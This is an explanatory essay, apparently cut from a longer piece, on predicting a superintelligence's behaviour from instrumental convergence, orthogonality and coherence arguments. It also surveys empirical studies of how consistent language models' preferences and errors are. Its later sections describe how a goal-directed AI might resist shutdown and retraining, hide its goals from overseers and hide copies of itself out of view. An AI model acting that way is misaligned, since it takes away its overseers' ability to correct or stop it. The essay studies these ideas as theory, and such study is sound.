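# Predicting what a superintelligence would do without knowing its goals

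## What is being predicted, and from what

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every cognitive domain. Forecasts of a person's behavior usually start from what that person wants. A chess player wants to win, for example, so she will probably protect her queen. But a superintelligence's builders may not know its ultimate goals, and nobody has an earlier system of the same kind to observe.

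In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass people in all intellectual activities and design even better machines (Nautilus, *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name*, 2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an observer can infer very little about a system's goals from its intelligence, but that much of its behaviour may be predictable anyway, because very different goals call for many of the same means. He thought it was more important to predict an agent's behaviour the more powerful the agent was.

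### Superintelligence, and whether one exists

Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, reserves the term "superhuman AI" for a system that outperforms the most able person at every task, or nearly every one, including doing research, writing successful novels and running a company. To avoid arguments about robot bodies, he allows the tasks to be limited to those a person could do over the internet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind and two universities, is stricter and requires the system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. The difference matters for a forecast because a system that outperformed every individual specialist might still lose a contest with a government or a large firm. The definition used here is the weaker one, close to Armstrong's.

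On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that also gave the term an official American meaning, a much weaker one. The order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Its definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so software that suggests films would probably qualify.

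On the public evidence of December 2026, no system meets the definition used here. The strongest challenge to that judgement came in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof has since been verified by the communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and its library Mathlib. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he did not say which model he meant or offer specific evidence.

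The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still cannot drive a car in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange and adds that researchers have no agreed threshold for superintelligence. LeCun's examples are not decisive, because driving and robotics are partly physical skills and a definition limited to cognitive work could exclude them. A concession from Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, carries more weight because he believes that superintelligence is on its way. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that models still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" before they greatly surpass people in every field. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,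 published at the end of November, also describes superintelligence as something "we approach". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extraordinary result, but only in one domain, and the definition covers nearly all of them.

### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of what it expects them to bring about. The chess program Stockfish is an agent within chess because it selects moves that lead towards checkmate, whatever its opponent plays. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for this pattern of choice and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Armstrong suggests an informal test for whether a system has a goal, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream wherever we put it and whatever we give it, ice cream is presumably one of its goals.

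A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as most people want to be free of pain. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Few people feel any urge to do it, but nearly everyone files because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with most other things they care about.

A utility function puts numbers on these wants. It gives every possible outcome a score that represents how much the agent wants it. Suppose a system's only final goal is to compute digits of pi, and its utility is the number of correct digits, in millions. It can run its present computer, which will certainly produce 1 million digits, or it can try to move to a faster one, with an even chance of ending up with 3 million digits or with only 0.2 million. The expected utility of an action is the average utility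 of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is its utility. Staying put has an expected utility of 1. Moving has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.6, so an agent that maximises expected utility will try to move. A second system could agree with the first about every fact and probability and still act differently. If its utility is 1 when it gets at least 900,000 digits and 0 otherwise, staying put has an expected utility of 1 and moving has an expected utility of 0.5, so it will stay.

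The same division appears in the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises the theorem roughly as follows: anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs together with a utility function. "Inefficient" roughly means that the agent wastes resources it could have used. The supplement gives the example of Aesop's fox, who leaps for some grapes, fails, and decides that they must be sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for a trifling price and the fox refuses, either he should not have spent energy on leaping or he should now pay the rabbit. No finite mind is perfectly efficient, so the theorem gives an idealised description, which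 may fit a particular real system well or badly.

### Why nobody can simply look up the goals

If an engineer wrote the utility function into the program, anyone with access to the code could read it. Armstrong calls such a function prescriptive, and calls one descriptive if an observer constructs it afterwards to summarise an agent's choices. He also notes that many designs, including neural networks, contain no clear and separate utility function. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Their developers use a training process that adjusts very large collections of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing the behaviour themselves.

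Training of this kind works better for beliefs than for goals because there is one reality to check predictions against, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the supplement to their book. But the scoring rule must be chosen carefully, since some rules reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the trainer rewards the system in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever occurs. An honest forecast of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a false claim of certainty scores 0.8. If the trainer uses the logarithm of the probability instead, the honest forecast scores best, averaging about −0.50, against −0.54 for a forecast of 90% and −0.53 for one of 70%. A claim of certainty risks an infinitely bad score. Under a good rule, then, two systems with the same information tend towards the same predictions as they improve.

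No comparable rule exists for what the supplement calls "steering", which means planning and acting to reach some outcomes rather than others. A trainer can measure whether a system reached a given outcome, but has no simple measure that cannot be gamed of which outcome the system is really aiming for. An inspector also cannot find a part of the network that holds the goals, because prediction and steering are not cleanly separated into modules. Good prediction itself requires steering, because a system that investigates a physical question has to plan experiments and change the plan if, for example, its magnets are too weak.

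Behaviour is evidence about goals, but the same behaviour can fit several goals. If a system has carried out every instruction it received in training, and its training score rose each time, it may want to carry out instructions or it may want a high score. Its behaviour would show which only in a situation where it could raise the score without doing the task. Armstrong's ice-cream test would settle the question if testers could put the system in every relevant situation, but for a superintelligence those include situations in which it has abilities that no system has yet had.

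### Intelligence as a poor guide to goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. In his words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a system would want something sensible just because it is very intelligent.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a restricted sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging his life around it. The thesis denies that this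 kind of skill is connected with goals. Whether a sufficiently intelligent mind would be moved by moral truths is a separate dispute.

Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues mainly from the fact that one can attach a reward signal to any measurable goal. AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that no computer could run, pursues whatever reward it receives as successfully as possible, and a computer could in principle run approximations to it. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to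 claim that there is a goal no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue, even if a whole society worked for a million years to build one, and this is hard to defend for a goal like counting grains of sand.

The thesis concerns which agents could exist, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very difficult in practice. But the mere possibility of such agents makes analogy with human motives unsafe. People who meet an intelligent stranger assume, usually correctly, that he wants respect, dislikes pain and resents being cheated. The assumption works because human minds are so similar. Bostrom's example is the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different but whose brains would be almost impossible to tell apart by physical examination.

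He also retells Yudkowsky's joke about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists treated their own attraction to the woman as a property of hers, and did not ask what a giant insect would find attractive. An alien would at least have evolved, so one might guess that it cared about food, injury and offspring. An artificial system need not care about any of these for its own sake.

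Human motives are sometimes relevant to predicting what an AI would do. Armstrong expects that people will model early human-level AIs on human minds, and that such systems could therefore have most human goals. An analogy to humans needs this kind of support from facts about how the system came to be. Even then, it may not narrow the forecast much, since Armstrong's list of humans ranges from religious saints to serial killers.

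### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom proposes three ways to approach the problem. The first is to start from the designers' intentions. If the builders can give the system a stable goal of their choosing, a forecaster can predict that it will pursue that goal, and can do so before the system exists by asking who will build it and what they want. The prediction depends entirely on that condition. Armstrong mentions a familiar programming mistake in which a team installs exactly the goal it specified and then discovers that it wanted something else. With a trained network, the team may not even be sure what goal it installed.

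A human template is another source of evidence. If engineers digitally copied a particular person's brain and then enhanced it, the result might keep some of that person's motives. Bostrom urges caution here too, because the copying or the enhancement could corrupt those motives. He is discussing a faithful emulation of a brain, which is much closer to a human being than a system that imitates human behaviour.

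The remaining route needs the least information. Some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, staying in existence helps most agents that have plans for the future. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Predictions based on these shared goals should improve as the system becomes more capable, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. But they cover only the means an agent will seek, so a forecaster may not know what it will do once it has them.

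The third route gives a first forecast when we know almost nothing about the system, and we can then correct that forecast using whatever we learn from the other two about the system's origin.

### Three candidate goals

Three very different goals make the problem concrete.

- Computing as many digits of pi as possible. This is one of Bostrom's own examples. The utility function is easy to write down, has no upper limit and makes no mention of people.
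- Keeping a measured score at its maximum. The system wants the reading itself to be as high as it can go, whatever the score was meant to measure. A training process that rewards a measurement might produce such a goal by accident. The reading has a ceiling, though the goal leaves open how long the system wants it to stay there and how certain it wants to be.
- Carrying out users' instructions within trained limits. The system does what people ask except where its training has taught it to refuse. This is close to what the developers of commercial assistants intend, and it is the hardest of the three to express as a utility function, because the outcomes it favours depend on what people ask for and on how the system interprets its limits.

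No one has shown that a superintelligence would have any of these goals. The pi goal serves as an extreme case. If a prediction holds for both the pi goal and the instruction-following goal, it probably does not depend much on the system's goal.

### Wanting and being able

To forecast what a system would do, we need to know what it would want to do and what it would be able to do. In the formula for expected utility, goals determine U, the score for each outcome. Abilities determine which actions are available to the agent. They also determine P, the chance that an action succeeds, provided the agent judges its own chances correctly.

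The pi-computing system would have a use for a computer the size of a planet. Whether it could build one depends on physics, engineering and who tries to stop it, and those facts would be much the same if it wanted to maximise a score instead. Some errors come from considering only what a system has reason to do, or only what it is able to do. A system that would benefit from taking over every data centre in the world may be unable to, or may not try at bad odds, and one that could do enormous damage may have no reason to. The two questions also affect each other, because an agent chooses among the actions it believes are available. A pi-computing system on a single isolated machine may just compute pi, while the same system with money and access to a network has other options to consider.

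## Deciding whether reasoning from goals will work

A forecast that starts from goals can fail for two reasons. The forecaster may not be intelligent enough to predict a mind more capable than any human mind. Or the system may not behave as if it pursued goals, in which case asking what would serve them does not help predict what it will do.

### Predicting a more capable mind

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors who tried to imagine the world after superhuman machines felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge's principle makes the weaker claim that a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict every decision of a more intelligent one.

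Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of their online supplement. Anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves could play them herself, so she would play at least as well as Stockfish. But a player needs very little skill to predict that Stockfish will beat her.

Chess ratings show how confident she should be. In the Elo system each player has a rating that depends on past results, and a player who leads an opponent by *d* points has an expected score per game of

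E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula gives a player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 rating points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The formula doesn't refer to openings or moves. It doesn't even determine how often the stronger player wins, since 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games average 0.91, and so do 82 wins and 18 draws.

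The result is easier to predict than the moves, even though the moves determine the result. The supplement explains that a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing all their consequences, and a stronger player knows more of those consequences. So if Stockfish makes a move that looks like a blunder, a spectator should conclude that she has missed something, whereas if a beginner made the same move, she should lower her estimate of his chances.

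Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that no person can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if she knows its final goals. He argues that anyone who could do this could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof applies only to someone who predicts every decision. A weak chess player can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, such as recapturing a queen, without being able to play like one. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He also points out that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs he describes as superhuman, knew that the program would try to win but not which move it would make next.

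Several writers whom Yampolskiy quotes reply that results can be predictable even if the steps are not. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, a prediction that requires no knowledge of its engines. Michael Nielsen suggested starting from what the laws of physics rule out. Contributors to the website Arbital imagined finding a giant alien machine. We could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

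Chess is an unusually easy case, though. We know that Stockfish is trying to win, the rules limit what it can do, and its rating is based on a long record of games. We have no such rating for a contest between a superintelligence and humanity. If we don't know the system's goals, we also learn almost nothing from the prediction that it will probably get what it wants, unless we add a claim about what it wants or about means that would be useful whatever it wants.

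A forecaster can't list all the system's options either. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated most of what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. So it is safer to predict that a superintelligence will find some way to do something than to predict which way it will use. A prediction that it can't do something needs a positive reason, because our failure to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists. For example, we know from chemistry that even a superintelligence couldn't turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

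### What no intelligence could predict

Some things are unpredictable for everyone. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present soon becomes useless for predicting the future. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson use the weather as their example in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. After about ten days, a place's historical averages predict its weather better than a large simulation of the atmosphere does.

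More precise measurement helps surprisingly little. If an error doubles in every period of length τ, starts at ε and makes the forecast useless once it reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

T = τ × log₂(Δ/ε)

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and the forecast fails once the error has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, and instruments a million times more precise by twenty. Quantum effects and thermal noise eventually set a limit that no instrument can remove, so even a superintelligence might be unable to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year.

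Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its exact course is not. For example, we know that July will be warmer than January. In other cases the statistics also shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson show that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. But they leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

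A commenter on the post replied that intelligence is not mainly about forecasting. People handle unpredictable weather by building things that work in any weather, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it. Other commenters noted that an agent can steer a chaotic system with very small pushes if it keeps measuring and correcting, but loses control soon after it stops.

If that is right, chaos limits what a superintelligence could foresee much more than what it could bring about. A system that understood this would tend to prefer plans it could correct along the way to ones that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. A system with the goal of computing pi would have as much reason to do this as any other.

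### Money pumps and the case for utility maximisers

Reasoning from goals could also fail if the system doesn't pursue goals in any useful sense. According to one well-known argument, a sufficiently capable system will pursue goals, because anything else would be wasteful.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and a dollar, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers a quince for the apple and a cent, then a pear for the quince and a cent, then an apple for the pear and a cent. The agent accepts each time, so it ends up with the apple it started with and 97 cents. After 33 rounds, it has an apple and one cent.

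No utility function over fruit can describe this agent, because the apple would have to score higher than the pear, the pear higher than the quince, and the quince higher than the apple. Philosophers call the trader's scheme a money pump. To show that a preference is irrational, Johan Gustafsson requires in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an otherwise rational agent with that preference would sometimes pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

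Circular preferences violate one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem. The conditions apply to preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with given probabilities.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
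- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if, and only if, it meets all four conditions. Some argue that a sufficiently advanced AI will act, at least approximately, as such a maximiser. Their reasoning is that an agent that violates the conditions will sometimes throw away things it values. Developers will try to remove such weaknesses, and so will the system itself if it can modify its own design. Training that scores final results will also give low marks to strategies that go round in circles.

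### Objections to the argument

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion would tell us almost nothing. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal. For example, the fruit trader's victim is a perfect maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history in which it makes those trades and loses its 99 cents, and 0 to every other history. Describing it this way doesn't help us predict what it will do tomorrow.

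The comment accepts Shah's logic but argues that he overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. In practice, the dispute depends on which utility functions we allow. If the agent cares only about how much fruit and money it ends up with, the circular trades are a loss again and the argument has some force. But the theorem can't establish that the agent cares about results, so we need a separate reason to think it does, which training on results may provide.

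A different objection is mathematical. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. Arguments about "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

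Thornley focuses on completeness, which is a stronger condition than it seems. Someone with no preference between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, because adding a dollar to one would make her prefer it. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave her still without a preference. If so, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which means her preferences are incomplete and no utility function represents them.

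She can protect herself from a money pump by never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose she can take the egg now, or give it up for a later choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar taken off, so she might give up the egg and then take the egg minus a dollar, losing a dollar for nothing. If she follows the policy, she takes the album instead. Thornley shows that if she knows what trades are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences, the policy protects her from every such pump and never requires her to act against a preference. He also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to her.

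Continuity also has a weakness, because an agent can violate it without guaranteeing itself a loss. For example, an agent might pay a cent to escape any risk of some disaster, however tiny. This is strange, but the disaster might have happened if the agent hadn't paid.

Capable systems will probably not eliminate every exploitable preference either. A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences. If one of its three directors ranks three projects X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, the board will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Firms with boards like this survive fierce competition, presumably because few outsiders know about the cycle and can sell the firm the right sequence of trades. Swindlers mostly rely on lies and threats, which consistent preferences don't protect against. Consistency is also hard to achieve, since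 calculating expected utilities exactly over a detailed picture of the world would require an impossible amount of computing.

Despite these objections, competition and training probably push capable systems towards consistency where inconsistency hurts their performance, especially in situations they often face. Treating such a system as maximizing expected utility may then be a good approximation, as it is for a firm that mostly tries to make money. How good the approximation is for a particular system is an empirical question.

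### Superintelligence as a collection of services

The argument also assumes that there will be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that superintelligent abilities could instead come from many AI services, each performing a bounded task. One of his examples is a translation service, which could surpass every human translator and know a great deal about the world, yet have no goal beyond translating the current document. Another service could design new services, so the collection could learn to do almost anything without any part planning for the whole.

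Drexler argues that a collection of AI services is not equivalent to one utility-maximising agent, even if each service is rational in its own small task. A city's bakers, plumbers and surgeons may all be good at their jobs, but the city has no single list of preferences that we could infer from theirs. To predict what the services would do, we would mostly look at what people asked for and how the services interacted.

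He does not claim that services would be safe. Bad actors could use them, and they could make dangerous agents easier to build. He also leaves open under what conditions a set of services might start to behave like an agent. His case that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value is weaker now, because developers have built agents that use tools to carry out long tasks. But such an agent can still be one component among many, so a forecaster should ask whether she is predicting the component, the company's whole system or something in between.

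### Experiments on consistency

Current AI systems are not superintelligent, but researchers can test whether they become more like consistent agents as they improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then made each model choose between pairs of outcomes, asking about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

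They summarised the answers by giving each outcome *x* a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts the choices well, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

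The fit was better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled triples of outcomes and looked for cycles like the one with the apple, pear and quince. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Larger models also gave each lottery a value closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected-utility formula requires.

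However, these answers were about imaginary outcomes, and a system can answer consistently without acting on its answers. The researchers partly tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance if there are many paintings, but it leaves many choices unexplained, and the model gives up nothing by saving a painting in a text answer.

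Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead. They wanted to know whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time. They used a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 12 has a bias of 2, no variance and a squared error of 4. A system that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time averages 10, so it has no bias, a variance of 4 and the same squared error. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

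The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The pattern also held when the researchers divided the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up a larger share of their error.

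Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases, which suggests that long reasoning isn't harmful in itself. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more, because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. An agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt, so it can't average several.

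Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failures are likely to be erratic and serve no stable goal. Extending this very far would be risky, because the tests had clear right answers and the models date from the first half of 2025. The researchers also expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, the case that worries many forecasters.

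The two sets of results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and averaged over many of them, which removes most of the random variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. An agent can have a consistent goal and still make different mistakes in pursuing it, as a tourist might take a different wrong turn on the way to her hotel every evening. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. If a small model has an error of 20, of which 10 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 5, of which 4 is variance, the share rises from 50% to 80% even though the variance falls.

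A superintelligence would also have to keep that variance low on long tasks. A system whose random mistakes piled up over months could not run a company better than the best human manager. A superintelligence might still fail erratically at the edge of its abilities, so predictions from its goals should be most reliable for tasks it does well.

### Signs that goal-based prediction applies

The most direct test, a variant of Armstrong's ice-cream test, is to block one of the system's routes to a result. If the system finds another route to the same result, testers can predict its behaviour better from its goal than from a record of its past actions. The record is the better basis for prediction if the system keeps repeating steps that no longer work.

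Consistent answers to questions about preferences are weaker evidence, but they count for more if they also predict what the system does when it has real tools and has to give something up. The forecaster should be suspicious if the only utility function that fits the system is a list of everything it has done, because Shah's objection then applies in full.

Whether reasoning from goals will work also depends on how the system was trained and how it is used. There is more reason to expect goals in a system trained on the final results of long tasks than in one scored only on separate short answers. If a service handles one request, keeps no memory and then stops, there is little reason to expect it to plan beyond that request. If its operators later give it a memory, a budget and tasks that last for weeks, earlier tests may no longer predict its behavior well.

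Of the three candidate goals, computing digits of pi is best suited to reasoning from goals, because we could expect more digits without knowing which algorithm would produce them. For the measured score, a forecaster would first have to check that the system is pursuing a high score and hasn't just acquired habits that used to raise it. Reasoning from goals is most doubtful for the instruction-following system, because it might pursue each task as a goal while the task lasts and have no goal between tasks.

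## Listing the means that serve most goals

If a system does pursue goals over long periods, a forecaster who doesn't know those goals can still ask what would help with most of them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expected such systems to try to improve themselves, clarify their goals, protect their utility functions from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

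Bostrom's own 2012 list has five items: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive improvement, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist.

Omohundro predicts a drive towards clearer goals, which Bostrom doesn't list separately. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing system whose owners also want it to play checkers. The system has to decide how much each game matters, and a utility function would settle that. This prediction relies on the arguments about coherence, so it shares their weaknesses.

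### Staying in existence

An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often make success more likely if it still exists later. So it has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on survival itself. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

The inference that an agent will try to preserve itself assumes that its later actions would make a difference to its goal and that nobody else would pursue that goal equally well. Suppose a system whose goal is to compute digits of pi can produce 1 trillion a year, and its owners plan to replace it with a machine that will produce 10 trillion. Letting them replace it would serve its goal better than resisting. If they planned to use the new machine for weather forecasts instead, the system would have a reason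 to resist.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to avoid anything that might get it shut down, at least until it has a copy running that people can't see. It might also compress its code to run on less hardware and hide a copy in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. They note that two humans could think of these ideas, so a superintelligence should have strategies at least as good.

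The possibility of copying changes the prediction. Bostrom points out that software able to duplicate itself need not care much about any particular copy. If each of *n* copies independently has a probability *q* of destruction, the probability that at least one survives is

P = 1 − qⁿ

If each copy of a system has a 50% chance of surviving, ten copies have a 99.9% chance that at least one will. Making one copy completely safe adds 50 percentage points if it is the only copy, but about 0.1 if there are nine others. Extra copies give this much protection only if they face separate dangers, which is why Omohundro, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), expects systems to spread their copies out. He thinks each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of the others'. A system that lets its operators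 delete one copy may still resist if they try to delete them all.

The prediction fails when a goal doesn't require the agent to do anything later. For example, Drexler's translation service doesn't need to keep existing after it finishes the current document.

### Keeping the same final goals

An agent's future actions will serve whatever goals it has then. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip-making system that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The system would judge this by which choice leads to more paperclips, and that is normally keeping its present goal. So it has a reason to prevent changes to that goal.

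If this is right, a system might resist retraining, hide its goals from people who would want to change them, and check that any successor it designs shares them. The inference assumes the system can recognise and influence changes to its goals, and judges the future by its present goals. It applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent routinely changes its instrumental goals when it learns something new.

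Bostrom considers preserving final goals a more basic motive than survival for software agents. Agents that can switch bodies, swap memories and download skills may have no lasting body or personality to protect, so an observer might do better to identify them by their final goals.

He also describes situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. If potential partners fear that the agent will break a bargain, it might give itself the final goal of honouring its commitments and let them verify the change. Other parties may also care what its goals are. Omohundro imagines criminal systems that accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid imprisonment. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip-maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as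 a goal. If refusing would result in fewer paperclips than obeying, the paperclip-maker should obey.

An agent can also have reason to change its utility function to free up memory. Suppose part of the function takes up memory that the agent could use to gain 10 units of utility. If that part has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a loss of 1 million units, keeping it has an expected benefit of only 1 unit, so the agent does better to delete it.

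In each of these cases, the agent's present goals favour the change. A goal can also be about the agent's own goals, as when someone wants to become more compassionate. If a system's final goal was to want whatever its users currently wished it to want, it would have no reason to resist retraining they chose.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Supporters of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality because they want their predictions to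 cover agents with any ends.

It is hard to say when an agent that abandons a goal behaves irrationally. The agent can take every suitable step towards the goal while it has it, and rationality no longer requires those steps once the goal is gone. Southan and colleagues conclude that the agent never fails to take a required step towards a goal it has.

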